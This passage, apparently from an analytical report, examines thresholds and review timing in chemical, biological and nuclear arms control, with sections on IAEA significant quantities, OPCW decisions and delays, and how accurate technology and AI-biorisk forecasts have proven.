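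In June 2013, the OPCW's Director-General asked the board for advice on a list that staff had drawn up of substances they considered riot control agents. The board's report covers 59 chemicals, including the 14 that OPCW members had declared since the treaty came into force. Others came from a list that one of the board's working groups had drafted in 2001. The final count was 60. According to a presentation to the Executive Council by OPCW (2017), the Director-General had also asked whether the criteria behind the staff's list were sound. That was sensible, because a board that checks only the items on a list can easily miss a mistake in the criteria used to produce it.

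The board compared each chemical's properties with the definition and concluded that only 17 of the 60 met it. Anyone who disagrees with a verdict can say which part of the definition the board misapplied, and a company that develops a new irritant can put it through the same test. The board still had to use its judgement, since the treaty does not say how many minutes count as "rapidly" or as a "short time". Its job was much easier than with the Novichoks, because irritants are on sale and in the scientific literature, so the board could find out what they do. Even so, it was presenting the work to governments in March 2017, almost four years after the request.

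### Where the eight kilograms came from

The nuclear agency's limits look more exact than either of the chemical treaty's rules. In the IAEA's 2022 Safeguards Glossary, one significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that readily sustains a chain reaction. Below 20 per cent, the figure rises to 75 kg of uranium-235, because a country would normally have to enrich the uranium further to use it in a bomb.

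This creates a big step at the 20 per cent line. One significant quantity is 125 kg of uranium at exactly 20 per cent enrichment, but about 375 kg just below it. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, calculates that those 375 kg could be further enriched to produce about three significant quantities of highly enriched uranium. One reason to set a higher figure below the line is that further enrichment takes time and gives inspectors a chance to notice, but the danger does not triple when the uranium passes from 19.9 to 20 per cent.

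The agency's standard safeguards agreement from the early 1970s requires timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" without defining either term. SAGSI, the agency's advisory group, had to define them. Cochran recounts that the group considered the problem for several years and decided it needed four numbers: the quantity, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detecting a diversion and the probability of a false alarm. In 1977 it submitted its estimates as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the agency accepted them on those terms. The plutonium and uranium values are still in use.

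*The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) traces the values for both materials to a 1967 United Nations document. They represent the amount a country would need for its first bomb. Officials usually put the minimum for a simple early design at five or six kilograms of plutonium, and the agency's figure of eight kilograms includes an allowance for material lost in manufacturing. The agency acknowledged that the nuclear powers could make a bomb from less with highly sophisticated techniques, but called these special cases that it did not need to consider.

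### The case for cutting the figures

Cochran and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. In August 1994, after several seizures in Germany of nuclear material apparently from Russia, they asked the agency to cut its figures about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235.

Cochran and Paine mainly argued that a competent designer needs far less material for a bomb than the agency assumed. American designers had known this since around 1950, and much of their knowledge had since become public. Safeguards also apply to countries with advanced nuclear industries, such as Japan and Germany, so Cochran and Paine saw little sense in basing the limit on a beginner's first attempt. They wanted the limit set well below the minimum for a bomb, because a country could take material from more than one place. They thought the allowance for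 manufacturing losses was imprudent too, since much of the lost material can be recovered.

A hypothetical fuel plant shows how much the choice of limit affects inspections. Each year about 15 kg of plutonium stays behind in the plant's equipment, and the operators can measure it only to within about 10 per cent, so the uncertainty grows by about 1.5 kg a year. After five years it reaches about 7.5 kg, close to the agency's figure of 8 kg. If the limit were 1 kg, the uncertainty would exceed it within the first year, and the agency would have to ask the operators to shut the plant and clean it out.

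### Why the agency kept them

The agency's spokesman, David Kyd, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that the estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said. "They set the benchmarks." He estimated that lower limits could easily double the agency's inspection costs of $68 million a year. Cochran and Paine reprinted this interview along with other reactions. An executive at the American arm of British Nuclear Fuels said that refitting plants to measure smaller amounts would cost so much that nobody would do it. She suspected that the critics really wanted to end the business of extracting plutonium from used fuel.

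Bruno Pellaud, the head of the safeguards department, gave the formal answer in September 1994. He wrote that the agency had reviewed the values repeatedly, taking into account the mass and type of material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and had not found sufficient justification for a change. He added that inspectors have some chance of detecting the diversion of any amount, so they provide some protection below 8 kg too.

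Weapons experts disagreed about whether to lower the plutonium figure. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, thought it should fall to 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at the Los Alamos laboratory for two decades, accepted that skilled designers could build a weapon with less material but doubted that terrorists could. He called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake".

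Mark's objection is reasonable for stolen material, but safeguards are meant to detect diversion by governments, which can hire skilled designers. Pellaud was right that inspectors can catch smaller diversions without a lower official figure. But that does not solve the problem at the imaginary plant, where the measurements are too poor to show whether a few kilograms are missing.

Cost is a legitimate reason to inspect less often or less thoroughly, but a poor reason to describe 8 kg as the amount for which the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded", because that is a statement about physics. The agency uses the figure to plan inspections, while journalists and governments use it to estimate how many bombs a country could make. In 1994, for example, the CIA estimated that North Korea had separated 8 to 9 kg of plutonium, enough for one or two bombs by the usual rule. Cochran and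 Paine calculated that it could have been enough for five or more. The agency could have kept 8 kg for planning and published a lower figure for the amount that could make a bomb.

The IAEA's threshold is still disputed. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. He estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted the same figure. He considers the agency chronically underfunded, which makes any change politically charged. But he also warns that if a country can divert enough for a weapon without detection, the system arguably has a gap that needs continual review.

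### Four tests of a threshold

We can compare lists, general bans and quantity limits by asking whether they cover unforeseen developments, whether anyone can check compliance, how large their safety margin is and who can change them.

| Test | General ban | Schedules | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the unforeseen? | Yes | Only if it fits a listed family | Only for named materials |
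| Can inspectors check it? | Partly, by comparing amounts with stated uses | Yes, at declared plants | Yes, within measurement error |
| Safety margin | No minimum amount | Wide for an arsenal, none for a murder | Negative for plutonium, on the US figure |
| Who can move it? | Members, by amending the treaty | Members, by a simpler procedure | The agency, if its members will pay |

The broadest rule is the hardest to check because it depends on purpose, which inspectors can't measure the way they can identify a chemical or weigh plutonium. The nuclear limits are easier to check, but they leave out some materials that could be used in a nuclear explosive. Neptunium and americium fall outside the agency's official categories of nuclear material, so the agency monitors them under a separate scheme with the states concerned. Its Board of Governors can add materials to those categories, but under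 the standard agreement an addition applies to a country only if that country accepts it.

For plutonium, we can calculate the safety margin, which is the amount needed for a weapon minus the official limit. By 1995 the US government allowed its experts to say publicly that 4 kg was enough for a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency's limit is 8 kg, so its margin is minus 4 kg. The US nuclear regulator requires its strictest protection from 2 kg, a margin of plus 2 kg. The regulator protects plants against theft, while the agency checks on governments. Still, the comparison shows that a stricter limit is workable when a single government sets the rule and can make its own plants comply.

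The margin also depends on the threat. Reporting limits of kilograms and tonnes are well suited to catching a government building an arsenal, but the people who attacked Sergei Skripal needed only as much poison as fits in a perfume bottle. Kelle suggests that member states discuss whether they want new tools for dealing with attacks on individuals. The general ban has no minimum quantity, so it covers even a tiny amount of poison, but investigators may learn of the poison only when someone falls ill.

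How hard a limit is to change legally is a poor guide to whether it will change. Under the chemical treaty, a single vote against an amendment can block a change to the general ban, which also protects the ban from anyone who wants to narrow it. The Schedules are easier to change, and members have done so once, when they added the Novichoks after an attack. The significant quantities should be the easiest to change, since they began as provisional guidelines, but they have stayed the same. Listing the Novichoks cost industry almost nothing because nobody sold them. A lower significant quantity for plutonium would have raised inspection costs for the governments that set the figure, several of which had just invested heavily in plutonium as a fuel.

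## How often to look, and how long action takes

A threshold is useful only if somebody checks often enough whether anything has crossed it. Members of the chemical and biological weapons treaties hold their main reviews every five years, an interval set by diplomatic custom. The IAEA gives nuclear inspectors deadlines of between a month and a year, based on how fast a country could turn nuclear material into bomb parts. Governments have often taken longer to act afterwards than they waited for the review, and neither schedule covers that delay.

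### Where the five years came from

Article XII of the Biological Weapons Convention, which Pearson reprints, calls for a conference in Geneva five years after the treaty's entry into force, or earlier if a majority of members ask the depositary governments for one. The article requires only this one conference, which met in March 1980. Members have scheduled all the later ones, at intervals of five to six and a half years.

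The biological treaty's drafters modeled Article XII on a clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. That clause also called for a conference in Geneva after five years, in almost the same words, but did not mention science. The drafters kept the interval and added a sentence requiring the conference to take new science into account. Article XII gives no reason for choosing five years, and the drafters most likely copied the number along with the rest of the clause.

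The Chemical Weapons Convention followed the same custom. It provides for review conferences after its fifth and tenth years, and then every five years unless the members decide otherwise. These conferences were held in 2003, 2008, 2013, 2018 and 2023. The Executive Council can also call a special session of the conference at any time, and so can any member with the backing of a third of the membership.

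The pace of science probably did not determine the interval, since chemistry, biology and nuclear technology are unlikely to have all needed the same one. The interval also did not change as the fields sped up. In his 2023 reply to the SAB, the OPCW's Director-General wrote that the scientific landscape had changed significantly in "scarcely five years", and that industry now routinely used some technologies that earlier reports had called emerging. The members also kept the same interval when the pandemic prevented the board from meeting in person for three years, which left it less time to examine more science.

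The longest gap between biological review conferences, from 1980 to 1986, left the reassuring declaration of 1980 in place for six and a half years, just as governments were changing their minds about genetic engineering.

One advantage of a fixed date is that reviewers have to report even when nobody is alarmed, and no government has to accuse another to get the subject discussed.

### Deadlines based on the time to make a bomb

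The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) based its inspection intervals on conversion time, which is the time a country would need to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal components of a bomb. Its estimates assume that the country has already built the necessary plants, tested its processes and finished the rest of the device. They exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the bomb.

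Direct-use material, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, can go into a bomb without further enrichment, but if it is still inside used reactor fuel, someone first has to separate it chemically. Indirect-use material, such as low-enriched uranium, needs much more work. The agency's timeliness goals, which its advisers proposed in 1977 along with the significant quantities, are shortest for the material that needs the least work.

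| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unused compounds and mixtures | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent; thorium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The goal is loosest for the most dangerous material. If inspectors came once a month and a country diverted plutonium metal just after they left, it could have finished weapon components about three weeks before they returned. Cochran found this puzzling, because he thought the conversion estimate was realistic. He worked out from wartime production and shipping records that Los Alamos must have made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also argued that a country with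 its own plant for separating plutonium could divert material that was already separated, so the agency should assume a conversion time of weeks, not months, for such a country. He wrote that limited resources and resistance from member countries kept inspections less frequent than even the existing goals required.

The IAEA has since relaxed the goals for some countries. Its standard inspection rules, developed between 1988 and 1995, assumed that any country might be able to process diverted material quickly. The agency's 2001 glossary allowed longer goals where inspectors had wider rights of access and had concluded that there was no undeclared material or activity. This is reasonable, because a country without a hidden plant would have to build one before it could process diverted material. But it depends on the inspectors being right, so the agency reconsiders their conclusion every year.

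By 2014 the agency had individual inspection plans for 53 of these countries, with some checks less frequent or less thorough than the standard rules required, and it planned to tailor inspections elsewhere too. In a report to its governing board, the IAEA (2014) acknowledged that its staff had focused more on completing the activities in the standard rules than on the detection those activities were meant to achieve. Under the newer approach, staff work out how a particular country could obtain material for a bomb, rank the steps by how important they are to detect, and set the frequency of checks accordingly.

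Technology has also made the inspection schedule less important. At the end of 2013 the agency was receiving data from 278 remote cameras and radiation monitors in 123 facilities. It could also inspect some plants unannounced, which makes it harder for a country to time a diversion for just after a visit.

The agency's 2022 glossary keeps the conversion times but no longer lists the three goals in its section on safeguards concepts, though the agency still uses them. *IAEA's NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (2025)* recounts that on 30 July 2025 the agency reminded Iran that the goal for highly enriched uranium was one month, and that a check was overdue. Inspectors had stopped work in June, when Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. The agency estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which the agency's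 head, Rafael Grossi, said could be enough for up to ten bombs.

Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the agency still had not verified this stock by mid-November 2026, 17 months after the attacks began. Iran said it could not discuss monitoring while it was under threat. Because the agency had based its deadline on the danger, everyone could see how late the check was, but the agency could not use the deadline to get inspectors into the country.

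### Calculating the response delay

Suppose that reviews take place T years apart and a capability arrives at a random moment between two of them. If it arrives t years after the last review, it has to wait T − t years for the next one. All values of t between 0 and T are equally likely, so the average wait is T/2 and the longest is T. Reviewers then need time A to assess the capability, and governments need time D to decide on a measure and put it into effect. This gives:

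Average response delay = T/2 + A + D

Longest response delay = T + A + D

If reviews happen every five years, it takes two and a half years on average, and at most five, before assessment of a new capability starts. If we allow one year for assessment, the length of the mandate of the OPCW's working group on AI, and two for the decision, about as long as the Novichok listing took after the board's 2018 advice, the total delay is five and a half years on average and eight at most.

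If the same treaty held annual reviews, the average delay would fall to three and a half years and the longest to four. The average saving is two years however long A and D are, so it is a much smaller share of the total delay when decisions are slow. If governments needed ten years to decide, annual reviews would cut the average delay by about 15 per cent, from 13.5 years to 11.5.

The formula gives too short a wait, because it holds only if reviewers notice every capability that has arrived. If each review has an independent chance p of noticing a capability, the average wait rises to T/2 + T(1 − p)/p. For five-yearly reviews with a 50 per cent chance of noticing, the average wait is seven and a half years. Nuclear inspectors plan for imperfect detection, and the IAEA's standard rules use detection probabilities of 20, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the material and the purpose of the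 inspection.

Random timing is a fair assumption for a discovery in an open laboratory, but not for an opponent who knows the schedule. A country planning to divert plutonium would do it right after an inspection, so inspectors should plan for a wait of T rather than T/2. A good forecast can shorten the delay, because experts and governments can start work before the capability arrives.

### The Moscow theatre siege and the treaty's answer

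In October 2002, Russian special forces ended an armed siege at Moscow's Dubrovka Theatre by releasing an aerosol of chemicals that act on the central nervous system. They freed hostages, but the chemicals killed 125 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. The association calls this the only large-scale use of such chemicals as of its report.

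Central nervous system-acting chemicals include the opioid fentanyl and its relatives, which are considered safe under controlled medical conditions. It was a hard legal question whether police may use them as a gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" if their types and quantities suit the purpose. The word "including" suggests that law enforcement covers more than riot control, so a government could argue that police may use chemicals other than tear gas and similar irritants.

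In its report of 30 April 2018 for that year's review conference, the SAB concluded that chemicals acting on the central nervous system do not meet the treaty's definition of a riot control agent, because their effects usually go beyond temporary irritation. It also warned that, with an aerosol, the dose that subdues people may be very close to the dose that kills them. An aerosol spreads unevenly, people respond to it differently, and police need it to work quickly. The OPCW's eventual decision, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), is based on these findings.

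The findings left governments to decide whether a chemical that is not a riot control agent might still be allowed under the wider heading of law enforcement. Australia, the United States and Switzerland started the initiative, which the Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) describes as the result of years of work. The Executive Council recommended a text on 11 March 2021, with Russia voting against it.

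On 1 December 2021 the annual conference adopted the text, which by then had 52 co-sponsors (listed in OPCW (2021)). It states that members understand the aerosolised use of these chemicals to be inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. Quinn (2021) explains in *OPCW*, a summary of the meeting, that the conference needs a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Abstentions don't count towards that total, so the 85 supporters made up 89 per cent of the votes for or against. If abstentions had counted, the text would have failed by one vote.

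Russia had several objections. In March, its ambassador to the OPCW argued in *Explanation of Vote on Agenda Item 14* (Shulgin, 2021) that the text was not a decision, because the sponsors' title called it an "understanding". After the December vote, the Russian state news agency TASS reported his complaint that the text ran counter to the treaty and didn't say which chemicals it covered. He said there were about 10,000 such substances, with uses in agriculture, medicine and other fields. Russia's ambassador in Washington said the move did not fit the treaty's subject and purpose, in a statement that the embassy posted on Facebook and TASS reported.

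The text names no chemicals, as Shulgin rightly said, but it covers only aerosols for law enforcement and expressly does not affect other permitted purposes, so farmers and drug companies have little to worry about. A list of chemicals would have left gaps, as the Novichok amendment did.

Shulgin's point about the title is stronger, because the supporters disagreed about the text's legal force. The Swiss government announced that such use was now forbidden. South Korea, a co-sponsor, told the conference that the decision created no obligations and only recorded a common understanding. Pakistan's ambassador complained more generally about the meeting's votes, saying that decisions without consensus would bring only "politicization and hollow grandstanding".

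The decision came 19 years after the siege. A review conference met in 2003, about six months after the deaths, so the five-year interval between conferences explains almost none of the delay. Members held three more review conferences before adopting the text.

The remaining time is harder to divide between assessment and decision. Some of it counts as assessment, because the board had said in 2012 that it needed technical information on specific chemicals before it could go further. Yet the main danger it described in 2018 had been clear since the siege. Even if we count everything up to April 2018 as assessment, governments took another three years and seven months to decide, longer than the average wait for a review held every five years.

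### Other delays

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay | What took longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous system-acting chemicals | Moscow siege, October 2002 | Decision, December 2021 | 19 years | Assessment and decision |
| Novichoks | Salisbury attack, March 2018 | Listing in force, June 2020 | 27 months | Decision: 23 months |
| Riot control agents | Request to the SAB, June 2013 | Briefing for governments, March 2017 | Almost 4 years | Assessment |
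| AI-designed toxic molecules | Published test, March 2022 | Working group's report, March 2026 | 4 years, with no decision yet | Starting the group: almost 3 years |
| Genome editing | Published method, 2012 | Biological treaty's expert meeting, August 2018 | 6 years | Reaching the agenda |
| Scientific advice for the biological treaty | Agreement to develop a mechanism, 2022 | Review conference, 2027 | About 5 years, if members agree | Decision |
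| Iran's highly enriched uranium | Last checks, June 2025 | Still unverified, November 2026 | 17 months, against a goal of one | Access |

Slow cases attract attention, so these rows are not a fair sample of the cases the treaty bodies have handled. The measured delay also depends on the starting date. The Novichok delay exceeds eleven years if it is counted from Vil Mirzayanov's 2008 book, and for most of that time the board lacked evidence it could verify.

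After the Salisbury attack, the board gave its advice within four months, and governments then took 23 months to negotiate the listing and bring it into force. An annual or even monthly science review would not have made those negotiations faster.

The nuclear agency has a similar problem even when its inspectors get in. Cochran argued that both the conversion times and the one-month goal were far too short for diplomacy to stop a country from finishing a weapon. The agency's staff would not have time to write a report for its governing board, which would then have to take the matter to the UN Security Council. More frequent inspections would warn governments earlier, but governments would still need a response they could carry out within days.

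### Attempts to shorten the delay

The chemical treaty's members have largely avoided the five-year wait between review conferences. Between the last two, the SAB met about every six months, so a new development waited about three months on average for the next session. The treaty also requires the annual conference of all members to review science that could affect how the treaty works. Annual conferences adopted the Novichok listing and the text on nervous system-acting chemicals without waiting for a review conference.

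One weakness of standing sessions is that an item can stay on the agenda for years with only a recommendation to keep watching, as AI did after 2018. The 2021 decision handles this better. Because it rests on the current state of science, the board must report on these chemicals to every review conference, and earlier if appropriate, so members will hear if the scientific basis for their decision changes.

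The board can respond much sooner when an event prompts the Director-General to ask it a specific question. After the Salisbury attack it answered in two months, but the question came only after people had been harmed. A publication could trigger the same process. The 2022 paper on AI and toxic molecules would have been a good occasion, but the Director-General did not put a special question to the board during that review cycle, and a working group started only in 2025.

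Members of the biological treaty have also met between their regular reviews. At a special conference in 1994, they set up a group to negotiate a legally binding agreement to strengthen the treaty. Pearson thought the text was close to completion, but the talks collapsed in 2001, seven years after the conference, without an agreement.

Short-term working groups are meant to make assessment faster. The OPCW gave its group on chemical forensics two years and six planned meetings. It gave the AI group one year because the subject was changing quickly, but the group's report appeared in March 2026, 22 months after the board recommended creating the group in May 2024. Setting up the group and preparing the report for publication took almost as long as the group's official work.

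The board can avoid some of this delay by starting early. OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025) recommends workshops on seven subjects before the next review conference. One is the science of chemicals that act on the nervous system. Another is the agents that members listed in 2019, because the board noted that scientists had published more about them since then. A third would prepare for possible changes to the Schedules and to the amounts that members must declare. If governments later want such changes, the board will already have started collecting evidence.

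Governments can decide faster when they vote than when they need consensus. The American think tank FDD (2021) argues that the two-thirds rule has allowed the OPCW to work better than bodies in which one member can block a decision. It found that Russia had delayed the organisation's decisions since 2017 but had not stopped its work. Abstentions are a bigger obstacle in the Executive Council than in the full conference, because they make the Council's two-thirds threshold harder to reach. Delegates to the biological treaty's talks still decide by consensus.

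Voting also has a drawback, because the outvoted countries may be the ones whose behaviour the decision is meant to change. Russia, whose forces used the chemicals in Moscow, voted against the 2021 text and can say it never accepted the other members' reading of the treaty.

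## How accurate expert scanning and forecasting have been when measured

The treaty cases are few, and people mostly remember them because something went wrong. Cases where a board correctly dismissed a chemical are rarely written up, so the record probably exaggerates how often reviewers fail, though we can't tell by how much. Several researchers have instead scored whole batches of forecasts, good and bad. The forecasters were health researchers, ecologists, military analysts and people who follow AI, so the results apply to treaty bodies only by analogy.

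### Counting from events and counting from warnings

The five biological surprises from mousepox to horsepox are a sample of events. A historian can use such a sample to estimate a warning system's sensitivity, which is the share of real events it flagged, but the sample doesn't include warnings that led to nothing. Estimating the system's positive predictive value, the share of its warnings that proved right, requires a list of past warnings, which omits events that nobody predicted.

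In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004) assessed predictions by the National Horizon Scanning Centre, Britain's main early warning system for new health technologies. They compared the centre's predictions of which technologies would have an impact with experts' views three to five years later. The centre had flagged 71 per cent of the technologies that experts later judged to have had an impact and had correctly passed over 73 per cent of the others, but only 14 per cent of the technologies it flagged were judged to have had an impact.

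The figure is low because important technologies are rare. The published percentages imply that only about six in every 100 were important. The centre would have flagged four of those six and about 25 of the other 94, so four of its 29 warnings would have been right. If only one technology in 100 had been important, the same hit and false-alarm rates would have produced about 38 false alarms for every correct warning. New science that changes what a weapon can do is probably at least that rare, so most alarms from a treaty board as good as the British centre would be false.

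False alarms would be tolerable if an alarm led only to a closer look. Simpson and colleagues considered the centre's accuracy acceptable. When the centre predicted that a technology would not matter, it was right 98 per cent of the time. However, the estimate of its sensitivity is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 36 to 92 per cent.

### Right direction, wrong date

Conservation scientists started scanning after biofuel policies caught them by surprise. President George W. Bush announced a biofuels programme in 2006, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, recall that conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental costs, which became apparent only much later. In 2009 Sutherland and his colleagues ran the first global scan for little-known issues that could affect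 biodiversity, and picked 15.

*Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) used scientific papers and news coverage to check what had become of 15 issues identified by an earlier horizon scan. Eleven had at least a moderate effect within ten years, and five of those, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become widely important. Of the other four, one had little effect and three had not emerged.

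This is a good result, but Sutherland led both the scan and the check, and news coverage partly measures attention, which a widely read scan can attract. The score also covers only the issues the scan picked. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* describes a different kind of gap. Before Covid-19 spread, the same team's 2020 scan had named diseases that pass from animals to people, but the team had not considered how a pandemic would affect conservation.

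In this method, participants suggest and score issues, and the organisers rank them by median rather than mean score to reduce bias. Sutherland and Ockendon found that the most successful issues were specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic. They had trouble finding participants who understood the wide range of new technologies, much as the OPCW's AI group found that its organisation's expertise was in chemistry. Other researchers have since used the method for biological engineering, which is closer to what the treaties cover.

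*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) is the closest test of forecasting accuracy for weapons. Kott and Perconti, both US Army research managers, collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology would be available anywhere in the world by 2020. A technology counted as available if a system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in at least experimental use. The scientists could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1.

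Forecasts about sensing, communications and other information technology averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. An older set of predictions shows the same pattern. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reports that a panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those on computers and communication correct. He suggested that computing was easier to predict because steady trends in its power and cost were already visible in 1967. Forecasters of poisons and microbes may have no similar trends to use.

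Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They also excluded statements too vague to score, such as "growing role of information", a rule that would exclude many warnings in treaty reviews. They rewrote hedged forecasts as unqualified ones. Their list includes predictions both that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aircraft and that no ground or air platform would have one, so the average score partly reflects which statements happened to be in the sources. They did not count technologies that arrived without a forecast, which they call perhaps the most profound limitation of their study.

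Forecasts did far worse in another study, which required their dates to be roughly right. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested forecasts from many sources. According to Kott and Perconti, an event had to occur within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 38 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14 per cent of longer ones.

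Differences in scoring may explain much of the gap between 76 and 14 per cent. Suppose someone in 1996 forecast a weapon for 2020 and it arrived in 2005. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks because the weapon was available by 2020, while Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the weapon came 15 years early. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. The errors ran equally in both directions, so a review body can't correct its experts' dates by adding or subtracting a few years.

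All of these long-range results need some caution. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from past exercises, partly because the forecasts were often too imprecise to judge. He found that the studies by Kott and Perconti, by Fye and by Albright shared many of these limitations. I would still trust their common finding that experts predict the direction of change better than its timing, because it fits the treaty reviews. Switzerland saw in 1996 that genetic techniques were spreading, and the OPCW's board had AI on its list by 2018, but neither said when the danger would arrive.

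### AI and biological risk

Researchers can score forecasts about AI within a few years because the questions are precise and the deadlines are short. The largest body of such work comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which often surveys specialists alongside superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered forecasts on threats to humanity from 169 experts and superforecasters. When it published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The participants had underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as was actually removed. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend, though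 the group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than its typical member's.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

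Most participants thought AI would not match the best team of virologists on the test until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, could beat the median virologist on the same test. Beating the median virologist is easier than matching the best team, but the result suggests that the participants were partly wrong about what AI could already do. They had to guess, because nobody had measured what existing models could do.

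Two later surveys produced closer forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores predictions for the end of 2025 made by 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media. In spring 2026 an expert panel predicted how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model nearly reached the panel's figure while the survey was still open.

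| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | It did, in July 2025 |
| AI matches the best virology team | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| Score on a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on professional cybersecurity tasks, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
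| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level from medium to high in 2025 | 30% | It did |
| Length of software task done with 80% reliability, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| Novices with AI who complete three laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% |

One event is weak evidence that the 30 per cent forecast was wrong, since things with a 30 per cent chance happen fairly often. The outcome was OpenAI's own classification of its models, which depends on the company's judgement as well as what the models can do.

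The last row shows an error in the opposite direction. In the summer of 2025 a non-profit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt basic laboratory tasks related to building a virus. It randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or with AI models. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict what share would complete the three main tasks. The median forecast was 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. The actual rates were 6.6 per cent without AI and 5.2 per cent with it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

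Superforecasters came closest, with a median of 16 per cent for the AI group. Virologists knew the laboratory work best but were furthest off, at 40 per cent, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The superforecasters' advantage did not hold in the 2022 tournament, where they underestimated AI progress more than the specialists did.

Only about four people in one group and five in the other succeeded, too few to detect a modest effect, so the trial doesn't show that AI was no help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* also reports that the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. And the models were from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the models of late 2026.

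The virology test and the trial suggest that experts can underestimate how fast AI acquires a skill and overestimate how much that skill helps someone in a laboratory. These errors can partly cancel out in an estimate of overall danger, but not reliably. The chemical treaty's board would need to assess separately how fast AI is learning to design poisons and how much that helps someone make them.

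The risk estimates are the least tested numbers in this research. When Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the results of the trial, the median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, but this change does not show whether either figure was right. Short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament does not help identify the better long-term estimates either, because participants who were accurate on short-term questions held no consistent view on long-term risks.

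### False alarms and quiet years

The treaty record contains few clear false alarms, partly because its warnings were vague. In 2006, the Netherlands was worried about weapons made of microscopic machines. No such weapon is publicly known, but the concern was about the wording of the ban, so it doesn't count as a failed forecast of an attack.

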